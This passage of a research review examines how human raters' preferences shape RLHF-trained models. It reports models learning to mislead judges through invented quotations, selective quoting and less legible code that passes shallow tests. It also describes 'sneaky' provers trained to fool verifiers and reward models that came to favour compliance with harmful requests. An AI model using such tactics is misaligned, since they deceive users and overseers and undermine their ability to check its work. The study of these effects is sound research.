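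In a separate comparison, the researchers ran one model with and without web search on a general chat site and hid the citations. Across 544 contests, people showed no clear preference overall, but they favoured the version with search when they wanted to look up a fact. So people can recognise some of the benefit of search without seeing citations. That doesn't explain why irrelevant citations were associated with winning when citations were visible.

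An experiment could settle the matter by showing people the same answer with a supporting link, an irrelevant link or no link, chosen at random. The text's length and quality would then be the same in all three versions.

### Finding features without guessing them

Miroyan and colleagues had to decide in advance to look at citations. If raters respond to something nobody thought to measure, this approach will miss it. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the features first and names them afterwards.

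They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. Without using the votes, they then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. This limit forces the network to find differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using a list where the other uses paragraphs.

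Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. To test the description, another model uses it to label 300 new pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes, holding the difference in answer length constant.

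The researchers applied the method to seven datasets and concentrated on five. They include LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models, and HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic. In Community Alignment, raters choose among four answers that one model wrote to express different values. The Reddit data use upvotes on comments that people wrote.

To see how much of the votes the features could explain, the researchers compared them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to a randomly chosen pair that B won. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

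| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. On LMArena, a few features, each describable in a short phrase, predict votes almost as well as a neural network with three billion parameters, but on Anthropic's data such features miss most of what the reward model learned.

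Across the datasets, raters tended to prefer structured formatting and direct answers that stay on topic. On LMArena, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, even with length held constant. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Both preferences are easy to put into words, but they may also be reasonable, since a list can make a travel plan easier to use. Raters also differed on formatting, and an estimated 18% of those in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs.

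Most other preferences depended on the dataset. Answers mentioning environmental sustainability won 34 points less often in Community Alignment, although three-quarters of its raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters rejected these answers because the advice was irrelevant, not because of politics. Someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event got a lecture about renting clothes, and someone who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. The raters had good reason to reject such answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

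Direct evidence shows that reward models absorb such preferences. On LMArena, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower, often because people chose an answer that complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on those votes picked the best answer on only 8.9% of safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would get 25%. When the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the rest of the test. This supports the second link in the chain from raters to models, at least for one very strong preference.

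### What the features leave out

The features miss a third of the reward model's gain, but much of that was lost before the researchers tried to name anything, so not all of it reflects taste too subtle for words. The average AUC was 0.67 for the features, about 0.70 for a predictor using the full embeddings, and 0.77 for the reward model. Reducing the embeddings to a few features therefore accounts for only about a third of the shortfall. The rest is information that the reward model extracted from the text and the embedding-based predictor did not.

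Movva and colleagues suggest that the gap partly reflects whether an answer is correct for its prompt, which is hard to tell from the answer alone. Their features describe only the answers. On Anthropic's data, where the gap is largest, combining information about the prompt and the answer raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. If the missing third is mostly correctness, raters were responding to a predictive feature that this method can't measure, and the 67% overstates how much their votes depended on style.

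The choice of questions pushes in the same direction. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because correctness might dominate the votes on them. That was sensible for a study of subjective preferences, but it means that nameable features explained most of the predictable signal in conversations where there was often no fact to get wrong. These data can't show whether, on questions with right answers, raters give the same features much less weight or fall back on them when the answer is hard to check.

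### Naming a feature and being moved by it

Some of Community Alignment's raters also wrote down why they had chosen an answer. The researchers had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations to see whether any of the roughly four features active for that pair of answers matched what the rater had written. At least one matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four features that were not active for that pair.

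The gap of 27 points shows that the method finds differences that people notice and mention. One rater, for instance, chose a cycling route because the list format made it easier to read, and the strongest feature for that pair was the use of a list. But the test doesn't show that the features caused the choices. Anyone explaining a choice between answers will probably mention a difference between them, and the active features are by design the main differences. Movva and colleagues also told the language model to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a discussion of AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI".

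Even when a feature matches a rater's reason, the wording can differ. For an answer about learning to draw, the feature was "emphasizes gradual, prerequisite-focused preparation before taking action", while the rater wrote that the answer was helpful to a beginner and moved from basic shapes to the next steps. A reason can also be easy to state but wrong. Another rater praised an answer for making it clear that the design program Sketch is made for iOS, when the answer had said macOS.

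The 67% therefore measures how well describable differences predict votes, not how much raters rely on articulable features.

### Confident answers and missed errors

An older study has the advantage of including a fact check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, suspected that raters rely on qualities that are easy to judge. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. Crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and different crowdworkers rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

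A regression of the ratings on the errors gave weight to six of the ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered them much less. Refusals were also the easiest error to spot, with an agreement score between crowdworkers of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

This pattern suggests that raters overweight whatever is easy to notice, but it has two other possible explanations. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, so it may deserve a heavy penalty. Random mistakes in measuring a feature also pull its coefficient towards zero. Since crowdworkers often disagreed about factual errors, the regression would understate the effect of those errors even on raters who cared strongly about them.

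The researchers also mixed in texts that answered a different request. Crowdworkers had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, yet they marked these texts as containing more factual errors. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then assumed its facts were wrong. If so, having raters judge each quality separately, as Coyne proposes, won't make the ratings fully independent.

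In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, when they contained fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

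That is strong evidence of a misleading cue, because raters got the direction of the difference wrong. However, the researchers checked the facts themselves, and they knew what they were looking for and could presumably recognise the tone. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may also strike people as more assertive.

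Assertiveness is also only loosely an articulable feature. Anyone can notice a confident tone, but "it sounded sure of itself" is a poor reason for choosing an answer. The crowdworkers would more likely have said that they chose the answer because it was accurate. So the tone seems to have affected their choices by changing their view of the facts, and asking them to explain those choices might not have revealed its influence.

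Later data suggest that whether raters prefer confident answers depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question was associated with a win rate 14 points lower in Anthropic's data. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. In PRISM, where people often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower, and those that declined to express any opinion did even worse. Readers of forecast rationales gave extreme confidence almost no weight, although it was the best sign of a bad forecast.

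### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

How a developer asks for feedback also affects which features of an answer count. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. Comparing the scores gave a different result from the direct choice for 59% of 500 pairs.

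That figure overstates the problem. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and the methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Among pairs without ties, about a third were reversals, whereas chance alone would produce half. Some of the disagreement between methods is also ordinary disagreement between people. Agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, counting half a point when just one side called a tie.

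Bansal and colleagues found that reversals were more common when the answers were close in quality. They also suggest that people give higher scores to dense answers but prefer accurate ones when comparing, though their own examples don't support this. In one, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules. People scoring the answers separately gave one a 2 out of 7, listing the rules it broke, and gave the other a 4. Yet two of the three people comparing the answers chose the one that scored 2, and one of them explained that it managed to make a riddle out of the task while the other answer was boring.

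In another example, the task was to say what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, using a supplied passage. One answer summarised the passage, and the other copied it until the answer ran out of space. All three people who compared them chose the copy, saying it was more informative or more complete. People who scored the answers separately gave the copy a slightly lower mark than the summary, 4 against 5, and two of them objected that it had only repeated the passage.

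Comparing two answers may draw people's attention to whatever differs between them, while scoring a single answer may make them measure it against the instructions. Someone comparing the two descriptions of *Age of Empires* could see at once that the copy had more detail. But the researchers picked these examples from a small set, and everyone in them had to write an explanation, which may have affected their choices. "It breaks the rules" is also as easy to say as "it has more detail". So the examples show that the method changes which easy reason people use, but not that either method makes people rely on easy reasons more.

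The method of collecting feedback did affect reward models. The researchers trained one model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the chosen answers by comparison, the model trained on comparisons had improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the answers one at a time, the two improvements were about equal. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback could therefore overestimate the improvement.

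Answer length made no difference in this study, where winning and losing answers both averaged 49.5 words. The answers were short and had a strict length limit, so people had little difference in length to respond to. A preference for longer answers on one site may therefore not appear on another, and a developer who wants to remove it can collect votes on answers of similar length.

### Votes with no preference behind them

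All these analyses assume that a vote or a score expresses a view, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. They describe both constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot, and non-attitudes, which are answers people give because somebody asked, without having an opinion.

Some raters judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, their two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of such cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was about 36%. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

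The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given different scores to an identical prompt and answer. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These proportions cover only the inconsistent scores, so they don't show what share of all PRISM scores expressed a real view.

Less consistent raters were also more lenient. In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. That helps explain why removing the least consistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The scale itself may account for part of the link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will also have a high average. The raters were also scoring how harmful a prompt was, not choosing between two answers.

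Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect the weights in this section differently. If some people vote at random, every coefficient shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion, so the true effects are larger than the estimates. The ratio between the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations stays about the same. Random voting therefore can't explain why irrelevant citations are associated with winning.

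Constructed preferences could explain it. A person with no settled view of two long answers might look for something to decide on and notice that one has more links. This would still be overweighting, but the weights would depend on the situation as much as on the person, and a different screen or question might change them. A little evidence counts against the strongest version of this idea. Miroyan and colleagues randomly varied whether citations appeared in a standard style or in each provider's own, and the style had no significant effect on votes. They didn't test a larger change, such as hiding the links until a reader asked for them or showing the relevant passage next to each claim.

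## Training experiments on legible and accurate reasoning

Researchers can learn from votes what raters reward, but they need a training experiment to learn what a model gets worse at when it is trained to earn those rewards. The experiment needs questions with known answers, a model trained on human judgement or a stand-in for it, and people who judge the model's work without knowing the answers. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

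### More convincing, no more correct

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve programming exercises from the APPS dataset, which had an average of 34 tests each.

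The models had seven billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and a task-specific one trained on people's assessments of arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too few human assessments of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

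The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They assessed a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts, so they were accountable for outcomes, unlike the students who chose beers in Simonson's study.

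| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. Correctness barely changed; with the general reward model, it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

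In programming, mistaken verdicts rose by as much as approval did. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. The same calculation gives the same result for the general reward model. Cai and colleagues found that explanations made model judges more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. Here, people instead became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with the task-specific reward model they did worse than chance.

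The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

### What the wrong answers looked like

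One reading question asked about redirecting money to free-to-read (open-access) journals. Before RLHF, the model used a loose argument about subscriptions and fees to defend the wrong option, that publishers would gain funds. After RLHF, it defended the same option with invented quotations about the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. A judge agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the figures had been genuine, they would have been irrelevant because they concerned national economies, not publishers. They resemble the irrelevant citations that were associated with winning votes in Search Arena.

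The model also learned to quote selectively from the real passage. In one story, the rulers are robots called Belphins. The trained model argued that they were an alien race and quoted lines in which they speak of coming from beyond the stars. The judge wrote that the argument provided the evidence needed.

After RLHF, some arguments were more consistent but no more correct. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which judges took as a sign that something was wrong. After RLHF, it defended the same option throughout, so these arguments were easier to follow but no longer gave readers that sign of a possible mistake.

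The programs became harder to follow after RLHF, and the wrong ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let the judge spot a missing condition. The program written after RLHF passed only 33%, but the judge couldn't follow its logic and instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed. "It passed my tests" is an easy reason to give for approving a program, and rewarding something close to it produced less legible code. Giving too much weight to an easily stated feature therefore doesn't always make a model's work easier to check, contrary to what the third link in the chain from raters to models assumes.

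### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of this result may come from faults in the training set-up. When they reproduced the reading task with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

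This may be because neither reward model received the passage when scoring answers. In the code, each received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without passages. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a quotation against its source, so it can do little except favour arguments that sound right.

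The language model was not much better informed. The code cut off each passage after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. If a model can't find the answer, the obvious way to raise its score is to argue more persuasively for a guess.

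In the programming task, the experiment's code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

They then fixed the reading task that used the general reward model and ran it again. Both models received the whole passage. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take in passages of that length, with Llama 3.1, and made it reason before choosing an option instead of afterwards. They also instructed the reward model to distinguish quotations that matched the passage from ones that didn't. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

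In another run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the lack of access can't fully explain why accuracy originally fell. The change of model or instructions must have mattered too. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of these two changes because each run with full passages used eight high-end processors for about three days.

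The re-run also had no human judges, so it shows that accuracy can improve, but not how often the improved model's wrong answers would fool people. Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run the programming task or the version with the task-specific reward model.

### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. A reward model without the article imitates a person who has only a few minutes and can't check every answer against a long text. Earlier debate experiments had also withheld the passage from judges. They said that popular reinforcement-learning software commonly shortens inputs in this way, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They still consider the deception unintended because they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive, though they accept that intention is a matter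 of degree. They described the work as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study it.

Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier debate experiments had help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that marked genuine quotations. The original paper also presents its method as "standard, innocuous practices", which is hard to reconcile with calling it a model organism. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw the start of each passage, so readers had no reason to notice the omission.

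Real people did approve many more wrong answers after RLHF, but the critique changes what that result is evidence of. In the two-feature model, a reward model that isn't given the passage gives almost no weight to soundness beyond what shows in the argument itself, and a language model that isn't given it can do little to make its arguments sound. Training can then improve little except persuasiveness. The rise of 24 points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is usually given the same prompt as the language model.

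The reading task also couldn't show a model losing accuracy to gain approval, because the model started at 52% accuracy with two options, barely above chance.

One of the original results counts somewhat against the critique. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, accuracy improved on both tasks. If that run used the same shortened passages, the reading model could have become somewhat more accurate, but training it with reward models trained on human judgement did not improve its accuracy.

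The reply is strongest for work that raters can't check in the time they have, such as a report citing fifty web pages or a change to a large program. The reward model might see the whole prompt, but it would have learned from the votes of people who had read little of it. The programming experiment is a better guide to such cases, because its judges had the whole problem and could run the code, and its model could already solve about 35% of problems before RLHF. RLHF made the model much better at passing a shallow check but barely improved its programming. However, the reward came from two fixed tests, so the experiment shows the danger of an incomplete check more directly than it shows any bias in people's preferences.

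### Training a model to be checkable

A developer could respond by training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They measured legibility by giving people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.

They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the starting model, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. Raters' preferences had not shaped this reasoning, and its repetition resembles the backtracking that Zhao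 and colleagues expect preference feedback to penalise.

The alternative is a game between two language models. The verifier is a small model that scores solutions. The prover is a much larger one that writes them, and its prompt assigns it a role, either helpful or sneaky. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They use the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RLHF, but the training data come from known answers instead of raters' votes.
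2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, right and wrong, to the verifier's training data and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. A verifier that accepted everything would be useless, so the sneaky prover tries to expose the verifier's mistakes.

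The exact reward explains why the game can cost accuracy. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover then receives

- s, if s is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −s, if s is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative

A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct answer whose reasoning the verifier can't follow, the same as for an unconvincing wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool across training rounds.

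With the first reward, the game worked in several respects. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds. By the end, people judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. These people had played no part in the training, so training the prover to write for a small model had also helped human readers.

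Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover still reached only 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This 20-point difference is the legibility tax. Checkable training did make the helpful prover more accurate than it was at the start, so the tax is a missed gain in accuracy.

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained many obvious errors, but its later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later errors, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. This training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors, which the researchers suggest using to train models that critique other models' work.

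Training behaved similarly across verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. Outside that range, the prover ended up hard to follow. It was also weak when the verifier's share was a ten-thousandth, but accurate when the verifier was as large as the prover. The researchers didn't tune each size carefully, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

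### Chasing a score

One variant of the game is closer to ordinary RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier. They continued each round until the prover got fewer than 20% of its training problems right. By then it had found wrong solutions that the verifier scored higher than right ones. After the verifiers had been retrained on those solutions for several rounds, the prover took longer to fool most of them and failed to fool some of the larger ones within the training run. People's accuracy at judging the solutions didn't change significantly across rounds, though this human study was another flawed pilot.

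This is a real loss of accuracy caused by optimizing for a learned score, with no raters involved. The verifier was trained on correct labels but still made errors, and training led the prover to exploit them. A drop in accuracy after RLHF is therefore not by itself evidence that raters overweighted anything. To blame the raters, a researcher would have to show that people prefer the same wrong answers as the reward model.

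The legibility tax is similarly hard to interpret. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to satisfy a verifier that is trained on true answers and also faces a model trying to deceive it. Raters reward answers that look good to them, which is an easier standard to meet. Kirchner and colleagues also say their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more readable. They tested only one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions.

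### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee used separate models to find solutions and to write them up. They trained the solver, based on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only to get right answers. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer while making the solution convincing. In the sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to distinguish solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones. Pressure to be checkable no longer affects how the solver works out the problem, because the translator is penalised if it changes the answer.

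| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the translator's advantage, though. The gap of nearly 35 points is much larger than the one at OpenAI, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. That could explain much of the game's poor result.

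The experiment also included no test with people. The translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but judges may find such solutions convincing whether or not they can check them. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator preserves those wrong answers. So far, the experiment shows that a clear write-up need not reduce accuracy, but not whether it helps people catch errors more easily.

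### Reasoning trained only on right answers

Many developers now train models to reason at length through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. If human taste for tidy arguments were what kept reasoning readable, this training should make it less readable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning before and after such training on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem.

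They used two measures. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and recorded p_k, the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. With T tokens in all,

causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write.

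The other measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning is complete enough to stand alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and asked a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scored 1 if the two answers matched and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient and does not check accuracy, so clear reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can score 1.

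The main experiment used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations that a reader could check. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, it became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

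The model seems not to have needed the vague reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. So in some cases the reasoning became less legible because it no longer helped the model answer, and reading it would tell a person little about how the model reached its answer.

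The decline was easy to reverse. On eight tasks with very low scores, the researchers first had the model imitate 2 to 512 explanations that a stronger model had written as if for a student. Sufficiency ended at about 0.75 with 512 explanations, compared with less than 0.1 with none, and larger sets raised accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The explanations probably taught new methods as well as clearer writing. In another test, the researchers added the sufficiency score to the reward without using any explanations. The reasoning became clearer, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward.

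In this experiment, reasoning became more legible without a loss of accuracy. The reward design may explain why the result differs from OpenAI's. Here, a correct answer with unclear reasoning still earned its full point and only missed a bonus, whereas the prover in OpenAI's game lost a point for it. The tasks also differed, and it is easier to write sufficient reasoning than reasoning that holds up against an opponent who writes deliberately misleading solutions.

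### Are the most accurate models the hardest to follow?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 open models that developers had already trained to reason. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. To measure legibility, they gave two much weaker models progressively longer portions of a correct solution, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Reasoning that spells out its steps should help a weaker model earlier than reasoning that skips them.

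The reported correlation between a model's accuracy and its usefulness to the weak readers is −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh out of twelve for usefulness. However, the overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which rises to about 0.27 without OpenAI's two models. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were near the top on accuracy and ranked first and third on usefulness. The terse style of OpenAI's models may explain the negative correlation better than any general conflict between accuracy and legibility.

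More useful reasoning also tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.68. In Kirchner's experiment, by contrast, solutions became longer and harder for people to judge. A weak model with no time limit can benefit from thousands of words that a person can't read in 45 seconds. Weak models found errors in mathematics more reliably when the reasoning came from a model that ranked high on usefulness, but on science questions this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length.

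Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with two reward models trained on preference data. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores were almost uncorrelated with the reasoning's usefulness (−0.09 to 0.02). If preference feedback taught reward models to value reasoning that is easy to follow, the correlation might have been positive. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because reward models learn mostly from finished answers rather than pages of rough working, and reasoning that helps a small model may not help a person.

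### When raters see only the final answer

If developers hide a model's reasoning from raters, the raters can judge only the finished answer, and on questions with checkable answers the model is rewarded mainly for being right. For mathematics, programming and similar work, there is therefore much less reason to worry that preference feedback will make reasoning neater but less accurate. In the experiments on such training, the reasoning was sometimes bloated, sometimes vague and sometimes clear, but it showed no general drift towards polished arguments for wrong answers.

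Ratings of finished answers can still favour persuasiveness over accuracy. When Wen and colleagues trained their reading model on correctness alone, it became more accurate, but human approval hardly improved. The model had not been trained to explain itself, and its arguments often left judges unsure. A developer who compared the two models by human approval could have picked the more persuasive one, even though it was less accurate. Adding a round of RLHF to improve the explanations would help people accept right answers, but it could also make wrong ones more convincing, and raters would not see the working that might reveal an error.

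Hiding the reasoning from raters doesn't fully protect it from their preferences. If the reward depends on how much raters like the final answer, reinforcement learning reinforces the hidden reasoning that led to well-liked answers. If raters prefer answers with citations, a model could learn to use its hidden reasoning to find something to cite. This matters most for tasks without checkable answers, such as giving advice or writing long reports, where no other reward favours accuracy.

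Outsiders would have trouble noticing this because the developers of the leading proprietary models release only summaries of the reasoning, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left those models out. A summary can be readable even if the reasoning behind it was muddled or, as on many of the tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, had little influence on the answer. Kim and Lee's translator also produces a readable account after the fact, but it learns from a verifier that has been given the right answers and many deliberate attempts to disguise wrong ones. A model trained to explain its answers using only raters' votes has a much easier test to pass.

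## Debate experiments with human judges

When a person rates a finished answer, nobody is there to point out an irrelevant source or a mistake hidden by a confident tone. Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out such flaws. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, one model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. This training favours honesty only if lying to human judges is harder than refuting a lie.

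### How a short debate can settle a long question

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One model, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks where the other seems weakest, so the debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers.

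The same method works on some problems that are far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her total, and says that 95 of them are below 500. That count is correct, so Bob disputes the other half, and Alice has to split her remaining 75 in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number that Alice says is prime. The judge only has to test that number and check that Alice's splits add up.

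Complexity theory makes this more precise. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, then Alice can be sure of winning only if

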